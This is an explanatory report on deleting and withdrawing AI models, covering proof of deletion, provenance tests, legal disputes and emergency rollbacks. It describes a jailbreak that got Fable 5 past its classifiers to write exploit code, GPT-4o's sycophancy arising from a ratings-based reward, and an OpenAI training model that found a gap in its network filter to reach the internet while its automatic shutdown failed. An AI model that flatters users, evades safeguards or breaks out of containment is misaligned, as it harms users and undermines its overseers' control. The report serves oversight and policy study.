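Deleting a model from backups takes even longer. A backup program often packs thousands of files into one archive, so removing a single file means rewriting the whole archive. Many companies wait for the archive to expire instead. The company in the worked example might keep each monthly backup for a year, so the last one containing the model would expire long after the 90 days Everalbum had to delete its models. Until then, an engineer who restores a backup after a server failure could bring the model back by accident, so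 the company needs a list of deleted items to delete again after every restoration.

Encryption can make deletion much easier. If a company encrypts each model under a separate key before storing it, destroying that key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including replicas and backups the company can't reach. The company then has to find every copy of a few small keys, including their backups, instead of every copy of many large files. Cloud key services commonly impose a waiting period before they destroy a key. Destroying the key also doesn't help with copies that someone has already decrypted, such as those on engineers' laptops. The company has to set up the separate keys before it knows which model a regulator will want deleted, because destroying a single key used for all its storage would make everything else unreadable too.

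### Statements, logs and auditors

The company then has to convince someone who can't see its storage that it has deleted every copy. The FTC has relied most on sworn statements, which make a named person legally responsible for the claim. But an honest signer can still be wrong about a copy that nobody mentioned. Nobody seems to have measured how often such statements are false, but the deletion certificates that Facebook accepted from Kogan and SCL Elections proved unreliable.

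The News Plaintiffs allege a more recent case in their July 2026 motion for sanctions against OpenAI. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative swore that the company's systems had no way to search a large set of chat logs for specific content. According to the motion, he testified in April 2026 that OpenAI could search its logs, and had already assembled more than 80 million conversations with identifying details removed. This is one side's account, and the public version of the motion redacts much of the testimony. O'Brien and Noveck (2026), in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, report that OpenAI did not immediately respond to their request for comment. If the plaintiffs are right, it took two rounds of questioning under oath to correct a statement about what OpenAI's own software could do, whereas the FTC had very little to ask Paravision about because the company wrote only one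 sentence on deletion.

A better statement would list every copy, with its fingerprint, its location, and when and how it was deleted. Internal logs can support such a list by recording when a program erased each file. But they miss copies on machines that weren't logging, and the company can edit them. Sending the regulator a fingerprint of the log each day makes later edits easy to detect, but it doesn't reveal entries that were false when they were written.

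An outside auditor can compare the company's list with its storage bills, interview engineers and search places the company didn't suggest. Suppose the auditor checks 300 of the company's 20,000 storage locations at random and finds no copy of the model. If 1 percent of the locations held a copy, the chance of finding none would be about 5 percent (0.99³⁰⁰), so the auditor can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 percent do. Random checks like this are good at exposing widespread neglect, but they can easily miss a single hidden drive. Nearly 200 locations could still hold a copy, and the calculation doesn't cover locations missing from the company's list.

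### Testing whether one model descends from another

If a suspicious model turns up later, an examiner can test whether it came from the one the company was supposed to destroy. How well the test works depends on what the examiner has access to.

Tests of whether two models are related can be very accurate when the tester has both sets of weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) checks whether two sets of weights could have come from separate random starting points. On 210 pairs drawn from 21 public models, it correctly identified every related pair. A second version gives up exact probabilities but is designed to work even when someone has deliberately disguised a copy. It could also show which parts of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B had gone into the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

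Often the examiner can only send the suspect questions. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, designed a test for this situation:

1. Send the suspect and the original the same random prompts, avoiding any with an obvious continuation.
2. Count how often the first token of their answers matches.
3. Do the same with the suspect and several unrelated models.
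4. Conclude that the suspect is a descendant only if it matches the original significantly more often than it matches any of the others.

If the suspect matched the original on 540 of 1,000 prompts and the closest unrelated model matched it on only 310, chance would be a poor explanation. On more than 600 public models, 90 to 95 percent of the models the test flagged were real descendants, and it caught 80 to 90 percent of all the descendants. It missed the rest even though nobody was trying to fool it. The largest of these models had 4 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model has. In a search through thousands of mostly unrelated models, false alarms would make up a larger share of the hits.

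Someone hiding a copy of a model would try to fool the tests used to trace it. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) notes that long further training, or removing parts of a network, can substantially change the features of the weights that some tests rely on. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a model by the internal signal linked to its refusals. This method withstands common modifications, but according to the paper, nobody has tried it against a targeted attack, such as training designed to shift that signal.

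*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a way to test whether a suspect model descends from another model. The order in which the original model received its training data leaves traces in the text its descendants generate. The developer can calculate the exact probability of a false alarm. The test requires either a large amount of text from the suspect model or retraining a set of models for comparison.

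### Detecting a distilled copy

A student trained on another model's answers needs a different test, since it may share no weights with its teacher. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the student with an earlier checkpoint from before the distillation. For each candidate teacher, they calculate

$$\text{score} = \ell_R - \ell_S$$

where ℓ measures how poorly a model predicts the teacher's text, R is the earlier checkpoint and S is the student. Suppose training improved the student's figure from 2.1 to 1.6 on one candidate's text but only from 1.9 to 1.8 on another's. The scores are 0.5 and 0.1, which points to the first candidate.

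Rawat and colleagues trained 24 student models and kept the 19 that had improved. The method picked the right teacher out of four for all 19. Without the earlier checkpoint, the same prediction measure did about as well as guessing for one teacher and was wrong every time for the other two. The experiments covered students with a single teacher and no training after distillation, a simpler setup than most commercial development.

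*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not need a checkpoint. It replaces each word with its part of speech, counts sequences of three to five of these, and checks whether the student's grammar is unusually close to one candidate teacher's. When tested on twelve public models descended from students of DeepSeek-R1 and trained further by other developers, it identified DeepSeek-R1 for all twelve, with both mathematical and conversational prompts.

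On the same twelve models, with mathematical prompts and the right checkpoint, Rawat's method found every teacher. With a checkpoint saved after the distillation, it found only three. With conversational prompts, it found none or four, depending on the set, even with the right checkpoint. Jang's result is clearly better, but twelve successes out of twelve are statistically compatible with a miss rate as high as 22 percent, and all twelve models had the same teacher. Jang and colleagues also warn that when their method identifies no teacher, the student may still have learned from one of the candidates, because the result means only that the current evidence supports none of them.

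Most of these tests need the original model's weights, its answers or an early checkpoint, and a thorough deletion removes all three. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) describes a method that works without the teacher's weights or training data, but it needs the student's weights, which a company hiding a distilled model won't publish. A regulator could avoid much of this problem by having an examiner give the model several thousand secret prompts before its deletion and store the answers securely. Nikolić's test needs only the first token of each answer, so the examiner could keep just those tokens, which would be almost useless for training a new model. Nearly all of this research is on language models, and its error rates don't carry over to face recognition.

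### Testing whether a model saw particular data

A regulator may also want to know whether the replacement model learned from the forbidden data. Membership tests are based on models' tendency to predict their training examples better than similar examples they never saw. But some text is easy for any model to predict. Rawat and colleagues tried using three standard membership scores to identify which teacher model a student model had learned from. One identified Llama every time, but none of the three ever identified the other two teachers. Identifying a teacher is a different task from detecting a single document, but the failure shows how easily predictable text can be mistaken for training data.

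A test that wrongly flags 1 percent of unused photos as training data will flag about 100 in a set of 10,000 that the company never used. The examiner has to compare that number with the result for photos that can't have been in the training set, such as ones taken after training ended. A clean result is also weak evidence, since a model can learn from a photo without memorizing it. The strongest evidence is a long passage that the model reproduces word for word, but models never reproduce most of their training data that way.

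Searching the training data directly is more reliable if the data still exists, but outsiders still depend on the company. The News Plaintiffs had to inspect OpenAI's datasets on laptops that OpenAI supplied, in a single room in San Francisco. They allege that OpenAI told the court it had no efficient way to search the data, even though it had already built tools to look for their articles.

### Hardware and cryptographic checks

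Some chips can sign a statement of which program and weights they have loaded. A regulator who has the approved replacement's fingerprint can use this statement to confirm that a particular server is running the replacement. An examiner can also check erasure on a single device by sending enough random data to fill its memory completely, then asking for the data back. If the device returns all of it and had no other storage or outside help, it can't still hold the old model.

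If the chip is secure, these methods don't depend on anyone's honesty about the machine they check. But researchers with physical access to such chips have extracted their signing keys, and a company under an order has that access to its own servers. No one has measured how often these methods fail when used to prove that a large model was deleted. They also check only one machine at a time, and the company chooses which machines to connect.

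All the other kinds of proof have a similar limit. Each covers only files, places or models that somebody has already identified, so prompting models and checking logs would not reveal a copy on a drive in a desk drawer.

| Kind of proof | What it can show | Errors found in 2025–26 work | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sworn statement | That a named person accepts legal responsibility | Not measured | Copies the signer forgot or hid |
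| Internal logs | When the company erased particular files | Not measured | Copies outside the logged systems |
| Outside auditor | That a search of a stated size found nothing | Calculable if the sample is random | Anything off the company's list |
| Descent test | That a suspect came from the original | None in 210 pairs with both sets of weights; 10 to 20 percent of descendants missed with prompts alone | Models nobody can examine, and deliberate disguise |
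| Distillation test | That a suspect learned from the original's answers | None in small, favorable trials; up to 12 of 12 missed with unsuitable prompts | Students with several teachers, and models nobody can examine |
| Membership test | That a model probably trained on given data | From perfect to worse than guessing, depending on the model | Data that left no measurable trace |
| Hardware attestation | What one machine is running or storing | Not measured for this purpose | Every other machine |

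For most companies, a sworn list of copies and an auditor who tests it would be the best value for money. Descent tests are more useful as a deterrent, because a company that secretly keeps a model runs a real risk of discovery if it later sells the model, though much less if it keeps the model only for internal research.

### When the evidence has to be kept

A deletion order can conflict with a duty to preserve evidence. The FTC's Everalbum order makes an exception for such evidence, but the exception doesn't expressly forbid the company from using a model it keeps as evidence or require someone else to hold the copy. Later orders should do both.

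The most closely watched conflict of this kind is over ChatGPT conversations rather than a model. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all chat logs that it would otherwise delete, including those users had asked it to erase, because the publishers wanted to search them for copies of their articles. OpenAI objected that the order was far too broad and broke its privacy commitments. The judge excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, and the order did not affect customers whose contracts prevented OpenAI from storing their data at all.

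District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on June 26. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used them to infringe copyright. That is a reason to think the deleted chats might matter as evidence, but a weaker reason to keep those of all the other users, who had no part in the lawsuit.

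The parties agreed to end OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs as of September 26, in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated October 9. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to continue saving logs from accounts linked to websites the publishers had named. OpenAI says it stores the remaining data separately, and that only a small, audited legal and security team can open it, solely to meet legal obligations.

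Whether OpenAI obeyed the order while it was in force is still in dispute. The News Plaintiffs allege that deletions continued after May 13, and that OpenAI had to replace more than a million conversations in an agreed sample of 20 million because it had not kept the originals. They also complain that OpenAI kept tens of billions of logs but compressed them, making them impossible to search. At a hearing in February 2026, the judge described an "ongoing issue" over "how and whether" OpenAI had complied. In March she ordered it to produce 88 million more logs and postponed a decision on an earlier request for sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The July motion followed. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers were still waiting for a summary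 judgment ruling in early November, so OpenAI may have to keep the saved chats for a long time yet.

Deleting data too early is also risky, as OpenAI found after erasing Books 1 and Books 2. These are the only training datasets OpenAI says it has deleted, according to a filing by the authors suing the company, *In Re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation Entry 996* (2025). MLex's *OpenAI discussions about deleting pirated books deemed privileged by US judge* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Judge Stein reversed a ruling allowing the authors to see some of OpenAI's lawyers' advice, but the company still spent months defending the deletion. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v. OpenAI again* (2025) contrasts this with the Anthropic case, where keeping the books caused the trouble.

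A company can avoid both kinds of trouble by asking the court before it deletes anything relevant, and by keeping no more than the case needs. In the worked example, suppose an app user's lawsuit requires the company to preserve the base model. The company doesn't need to keep all three copies of the final weights, and it doesn't need the checkpoints unless the dispute is about how training progressed. It can encrypt one copy, give the file to a custodian and the key to the court, and erase the other 35 copies within its reach. An expert can also use the preserved copy to run the most accurate test on any suspicious model. When the lawsuit ends, the court destroys the key, and under terms like Everalbum's the company then has thirty days to swear that the last copy is gone.

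## Withdrawing a deployed model

Finding and erasing every copy of a model can take months, but a developer that runs the model on its own servers can end public access within hours. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic cut off every user of its two most advanced models less than five hours after the US Commerce Department restricted who could have them. It restored access on July 1.

The effect of withdrawing a model depends on whether anyone else has a copy. Anthropic and OpenAI could switch off their models for everyone, but Google and the AI company Runway had published their models' weights, so people with copies could keep using them whatever the companies did.

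### The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on June 9. Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so Anthropic limited it to Project Glasswing, a program in which a small group of organizations use it to defend their own systems. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block risky cybersecurity work.

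Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past those safeguards (a "jailbreak"). They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, and he did so the same day.

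Officials first tried to persuade Anthropic to act without an order. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a company source who said the government called at 1 p.m. on June 12, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor and left the models running. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model and warned of criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

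The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not Americans. Anthropic cut off Americans too because, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. A developer able to do so might have kept serving them.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recorded when the service stopped by running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model replied just before 9:58 p.m. Eastern time, but a minute later the script received an error message with instructions to use Opus 4.8 instead. The order did not affect Opus 4.8, an older and less powerful Anthropic model, so most customers had a substitute at once.

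### Whether the order had good grounds

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. One lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a license when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), found no precedent for applying the second power to every foreigner.

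More fundamentally, it is unclear whether using a hosted model counts as an export. A customer of Fable 5 sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export, provided that no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have this power.

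Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government over the order on June 23. The suit ended after access returned, according to a July note from the company's law firm, Spencer Fane (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). As with the FTC's AI settlements, no judge has examined the order's legal basis in a contested case.

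The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic had shared Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending a system normally ask.

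Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and it chose both the tests and the reviewer. But outsiders can easily check the finding about other models. If it is right, the withdrawal did almost nothing about the jailbreak that prompted it, because Anthropic had sent its customers to Opus 4.8, which could do the same work without a jailbreak.

The government's concern went beyond that one technique. An official told Axios that no other model had passed the bar Mythos set, and that any model at that level would have to go through the administration before release. Herrera and Nolan describe a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved 111 organizations for access to Mythos and later learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm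 they suspected of having ties to China.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and he referred questions about the analysis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's testing body. He also confirmed that no other agency had formally reviewed the order and said the rules did not require such a review.

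According to Anthropic, researchers from the same center have since tested both the old and new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If they already thought so on June 12, it is hard to see what the department's evaluation found wrong with Fable 5. A worry about who had Mythos would better explain the order, but it would not have required withdrawing Fable 5 from the public.

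### Who lost access, and how the models returned

The order affected even Legion, an American company, because some of its software developers are Canadians working in Canada. In its complaint, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that a company that falls behind during a suspension can't catch up later. That was probably an exaggeration, since the suspension lasted 19 days and Opus 4.8 was still available, but nobody knew in June how long it would last.

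The loss was more serious for people doing security work. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the industry. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access to the two models while evaluating them. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees. It therefore shut out some of the people best placed to find out whether the danger was real and to fix it.

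Access came back in stages. On June 26 Lutnick lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and for foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first, presumably because the government could name everyone who would get it. The Commerce Department dropped the remaining controls on June 30. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day and said it would do the same on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as quickly as possible.

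Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and it passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic described no change to the model itself. The government had objected to a fault in the old classifier, which the company fixed by training a better one. If the department had ordered the weights destroyed on June 12, Anthropic would have lost a valuable model because of a fault in a separate, much smaller program.

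Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that officials did not immediately say which changes or assurances had led them to lift the export controls, so another developer in the same position would not know what it had to do to get its model back.

Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale for judging jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each one on four things:

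- how much it adds to what attackers can already do with other tools;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily someone could discover it.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first of these. A shared scale would have given the two sides something definite to argue about on June 12. But Anthropic has promised only to start work on countermeasures immediately in the worst cases, and it has not named a score at which it would take a model offline.

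### From withdrawal to licensing

The order also changed how other companies release models. At the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on June 26 to only a small group of partners, and it waited for approval in July before offering the model widely. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that such steps amount to licensing, although the president's executive order of June 2 expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. Kessler's testimony supports him. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to cooperate voluntarily, Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

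The administration finished a framework for such releases in August but kept it secret. In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still did not know which models it covered.

Conner accepts that a government may sometimes have to restrict a dangerous model, and that another administration might also have restricted Mythos. He wants Congress to make the power explicit and temporary, with public disclosure and court review. Anthropic took a similar position in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It supported a power to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law, but objected to recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users over "a narrow potential jailbreak".

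Their criticism of the procedure is convincing. Because a withdrawal can be undone, officials can reasonably order one on weaker evidence than destruction would require, and in an emergency they may have to act before the evidence is complete. That makes it more important that they give reasons soon afterwards and that someone independent can reverse the decision. Anthropic's customers had to wait for private talks between the company and the government to end.

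### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

In April 2025, without any government involvement, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It had finished releasing the update on April 25. Users soon posted conversations in which the chatbot praised absurd business plans and congratulated people for stopping their medication. Researchers call this tendency to flatter and agree sycophancy.

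Late on April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model. This took about 24 hours, longer than Anthropic's shutdown, because OpenAI had to replace the model without interrupting the service.

On May 2, OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. The update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement. One of them used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as an extra reward in training. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and the company concluded that the new reward had probably weakened an existing one that limited flattery.

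OpenAI had found nothing wrong in its standard tests, and a trial with a small share of users had gone well. Some of the staff who try out models by hand had felt that the new version was slightly off. But OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, and it relied on the test and trial results.

OpenAI promised to add such tests, to let volunteers try some updates early, and to block a launch over bad behavior even when the measurements looked good. The last promise matters most, because the company's own testers had noticed the problem and the company had overruled them.

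The rollback went smoothly because OpenAI still had a recent version that users knew, but that version was not necessarily safe. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him. He died two weeks before the update came out, so if his parents' account is right, the version OpenAI restored, or one very close to it, also had serious faults.

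### Retiring GPT-4o for good

OpenAI found it harder to retire GPT-4o than to roll it back. On August 7, 2025, it launched GPT-5 and removed the older model from ChatGPT's menu the same day, without warning. Some users had built their work around GPT-4o's style, and others wrote that they had lost a friend. A day later the chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying customers would get the model back, and they had it within a week. He promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

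OpenAI gave users two weeks' notice, announcing on January 29, 2026, that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. The company reported that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model on a given day, though given ChatGPT's size that was probably several hundred thousand people. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. Developers could still use GPT-4o for the time being through the company's programming interface.

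Many of the protesters valued GPT-4o for its warmth, which critics thought made it dangerous for vulnerable people. A developer that withdraws a model for encouraging dependence should therefore expect the loudest objections from the users it is trying to protect. Their distress is real, and a sudden removal makes it worse, but that distress is weak evidence that the model was good for them.

Business customers mainly need a retirement date. Google Cloud, which offers Fable 5 to its own customers, lists the model's retirement as "Not sooner than June 8, 2027". This helps companies plan for an ordinary retirement, but it can't protect anyone from an emergency order like the one in June.

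### Google's removal of Gemma from one website

Google publishes the weights of its Gemma family of models for developers to download. Until the start of November 2025, people could also try Gemma on AI Studio, a Google website for testing models. Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to Google's chief executive that Gemma, when asked whether she had ever been accused of rape, had invented an accusation and supporting details. She told Google to shut Gemma down until the company could control it.

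Within days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio. It said that it had never meant the model as a consumer product, and that non-developers had been using the site to ask Gemma factual questions. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's API, and the weights were still available to download.

This response was narrow but had some logic. A member of the public who visits a Google website may take an answer about a senator as fact, while a developer testing a small model is more likely to know that it makes things up. Removing Gemma from the site made that misunderstanding less likely, but anyone with a copy of the weights could still get the model to produce the false statement.

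Google could not have done everything Blackburn asked. It could have closed its own interface, deleted its download pages and trained a corrected version, but people who had already downloaded the old version would not have had to install the new one.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the loss of recall

The New York company Runway published the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. The model's training images came from LAION-5B, a list of links to more than five billion images. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. He recommended that sites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 wherever feasible, unless those models had safeguards.

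Runway took its page down on August 29, 2024, more than eight months later. It said this was a planned retirement of research models it no longer maintained.

By then the model had been public for almost two years. The main file was about 4 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a memory stick, and users had trained thousands of their own versions from it. Other people soon put a copy of the deleted page back on Hugging Face under a similar name. The removal mostly inconvenienced developers whose programs downloaded the file from Runway's page, and they could fix this by changing the address. People who had already downloaded the model to make abusive images could keep using it.

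To recall a model, a company has to know who holds it and be able to disable their copies. Anthropic could do this because every request for Fable 5 passed through servers that it or a partner controlled. Runway had no list of the people who had downloaded its file. In its license, Runway asked users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version and reserved a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but it had no way to use that right because a file of weights has no connection to its publisher. The license also gave users a perpetual and irrevocable copyright permission.

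A government is in much the same position. If Anthropic had published Mythos 5's weights on June 9, Lutnick's letter three days later would have bound the company but not the people who had already downloaded them. A recall under the EU's AI Act would run into the same difficulty. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after developers have lost control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Large hosting sites are one plausible chokepoint, since most people get their models from a few of them. Removing a model from those sites would make new copies harder to find and reduce accidental use, but anyone determined to keep the model could still do so.

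A developer that publishes a model's weights therefore permanently gives up the power to recall it. It can still have good reasons to publish, because outside researchers can study the model and customers don't depend on a company that might switch it off. Legion's Canadian developers would have kept working in June if they had been using a model on their own machines.

### What outsiders can check

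Customers can confirm a model's withdrawal for themselves, which is an advantage over destruction. Willison needed only a short script to learn, to within about a minute, when his access to Fable 5 ended. Nobody outside Everalbum could similarly confirm the deletion of the face-recognition models it had to destroy, and the public evidence of that deletion is one sentence in the company's own report.

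A mistaken withdrawal also does less harm than a mistaken destruction order. If the Commerce Department was wrong about Fable 5, Anthropic's customers had to use a weaker model for 19 days. Had the department wrongly ordered the model destroyed, the company would have had to pay to train it again. But because a withdrawal is so easily reversed, it is a poor remedy against a company that built its model unlawfully.

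A script like Willison's tests only public access to a model. It can't show whether employees are still using the model, whether engineers are training a successor on its answers, or how many copies of the weights exist.

| Case | How fast access ended | What replaced the model | Did it return? | What is not known about the copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Under 5 hours after the order | Opus 4.8 | Yes, after 19 days; 14 for Mythos 5's approved users | Who used the models inside Anthropic in the meantime, and for what |
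| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | About a day from the start of the rollback | The previous version of GPT-4o | OpenAI did not announce a return | Whether OpenAI kept the faulty version's weights or trained on its answers |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | The same day, without notice | GPT-5 | Yes, for paying users, within a week | Little in doubt, as developers could still use the model |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | After two weeks' notice | Newer GPT-5 models | Not after the protests that February | How long OpenAI will keep the weights, and who may use them |
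| Gemma on AI Studio, November 2025 | Within days of the complaint | Nothing on that site for Gemma's users in particular | Google announced no plan to restore it | How many downloaded copies are in use |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, August 2024 | At once on Runway's page, never elsewhere | Copies that other people posted | Yes, through those copies | How many copies and variants exist, and whether Runway kept its own |

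The gap matters most in the Anthropic case because the government considered the model dangerous. Lutnick's letter restricted access by foreign nationals, which left Anthropic's American employees free to keep running both models throughout the withdrawal. Some of them probably had to, to test the new classifier. The restrictions would not have stopped one of those employees from misusing the model, or the model itself from causing harm inside the company.

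## Designing rollback and decommissioning for frontier models

A developer that has to withdraw a model in an emergency can use only the records, contracts and spare versions it already has. Runway couldn't recall Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2024 because it had published the weights in 2022. Anthropic cut off its American customers in June 2026 because it had no reliable way to tell them from foreign ones.

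O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) made an early case in *Deployment corrections* for planning rollbacks ahead of time, and much current thinking follows their work. They argued that some catastrophic risks may emerge only after a model's release, and set out a cycle of preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. They also warned that pulling a model back can harm the company, which gives it a reason to hesitate.

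Their framework mainly covers access to a model. A developer also needs a plan for decommissioning, which means permanently ending a model's use and deciding what happens to its weights, copies and derivatives.

### Before training and release

The developer should start a lineage record before training begins. It should list the data and models behind each new model, with dates, including any model that only labeled or filtered the training data. Paravision did not tell the FTC when it trained its replacement models, so outsiders can't tell whether it used the old models to build them. An assessor can test a lineage record by picking 20 weight files at random from the company's storage and asking what data and models each one came from.

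The developer should also store its data separately by source and save a checkpoint before each new source enters training. If a court later rules against the use of one source, engineers can resume from the checkpoint saved before that source was added. This avoids the loss of accuracy that splitting a model into shards can cause. An assessor can ask the developer to load one of these checkpoints and show that it still works.

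Before releasing a model, a company needs an earlier version to fall back on. OpenAI had one for GPT-4o, but it had never tested that version for sycophancy. Whenever engineers add a safety test, they should run it on the fallback as well as the new model. They should also send the fallback a small share of real traffic each month to check that it still works with customers' software.

Contracts have to cover copies held by customers and cloud partners, because a deletion request like the ones Rite Aid had to send its vendors isn't binding. The developer can require these holders to list their copies, disable them within hours of a notice and delete them by a fixed date. Installed software can also be set to stop working unless the developer renews its license each day. An assessor should read the contracts and test the license shutoff on one customer's machine.

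The last decision before release is whether to publish the weights, which the developer could never recall. A developer that is unsure can offer the model only through its own servers for the first six months, when people are likely to discover many of its faults. Whoever approves publication should sign a statement that the company accepts the risk of releasing a model it can never withdraw.

### Triggers, authority and rehearsals

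A useful trigger specifies an observable condition, a time limit and an action. Before the faulty GPT-4o update, some of OpenAI's testers felt the model was slightly off, but no rule required a delay in response to their concerns.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a better rule for research. When the company's monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

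OpenAI responded much more slowly a month later. On September 20, a model in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web without live internet access. It found a gap in the filter on internet address lookups and used it to reach a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and ending the run by hand took about another two and a half hours. Under the August rule, the teams should have paused the run about two hours sooner.

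OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, dates the resulting pause in training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. According to the company's incident report, quoted by IANS, OpenAI first stopped the affected run and "subsequently" decided to pause the rest. An outsider checking a pause therefore needs to know when each job stopped.

OpenAI has since described a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives a maximum of 35 seconds between a decision to intervene and the end of the model's output. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how it works. The monitor sends Control Room the number of the job to stop. The next time that job requests output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission. The delay arises because the software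 stores permissions for a short time. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests.

This is a sound design, but the 35 seconds don't include the time to notice a problem and decide what to do. The figure also applies only to research jobs. OpenAI's public services run on a separate system, which the company says it can already take offline.

A named duty officer should have the authority to suspend a model without asking the executives responsible for its revenue. A different person, also outside the product team, should decide when to restore it. Otherwise, the hesitation that O'Brien and colleagues warned about will affect both decisions.

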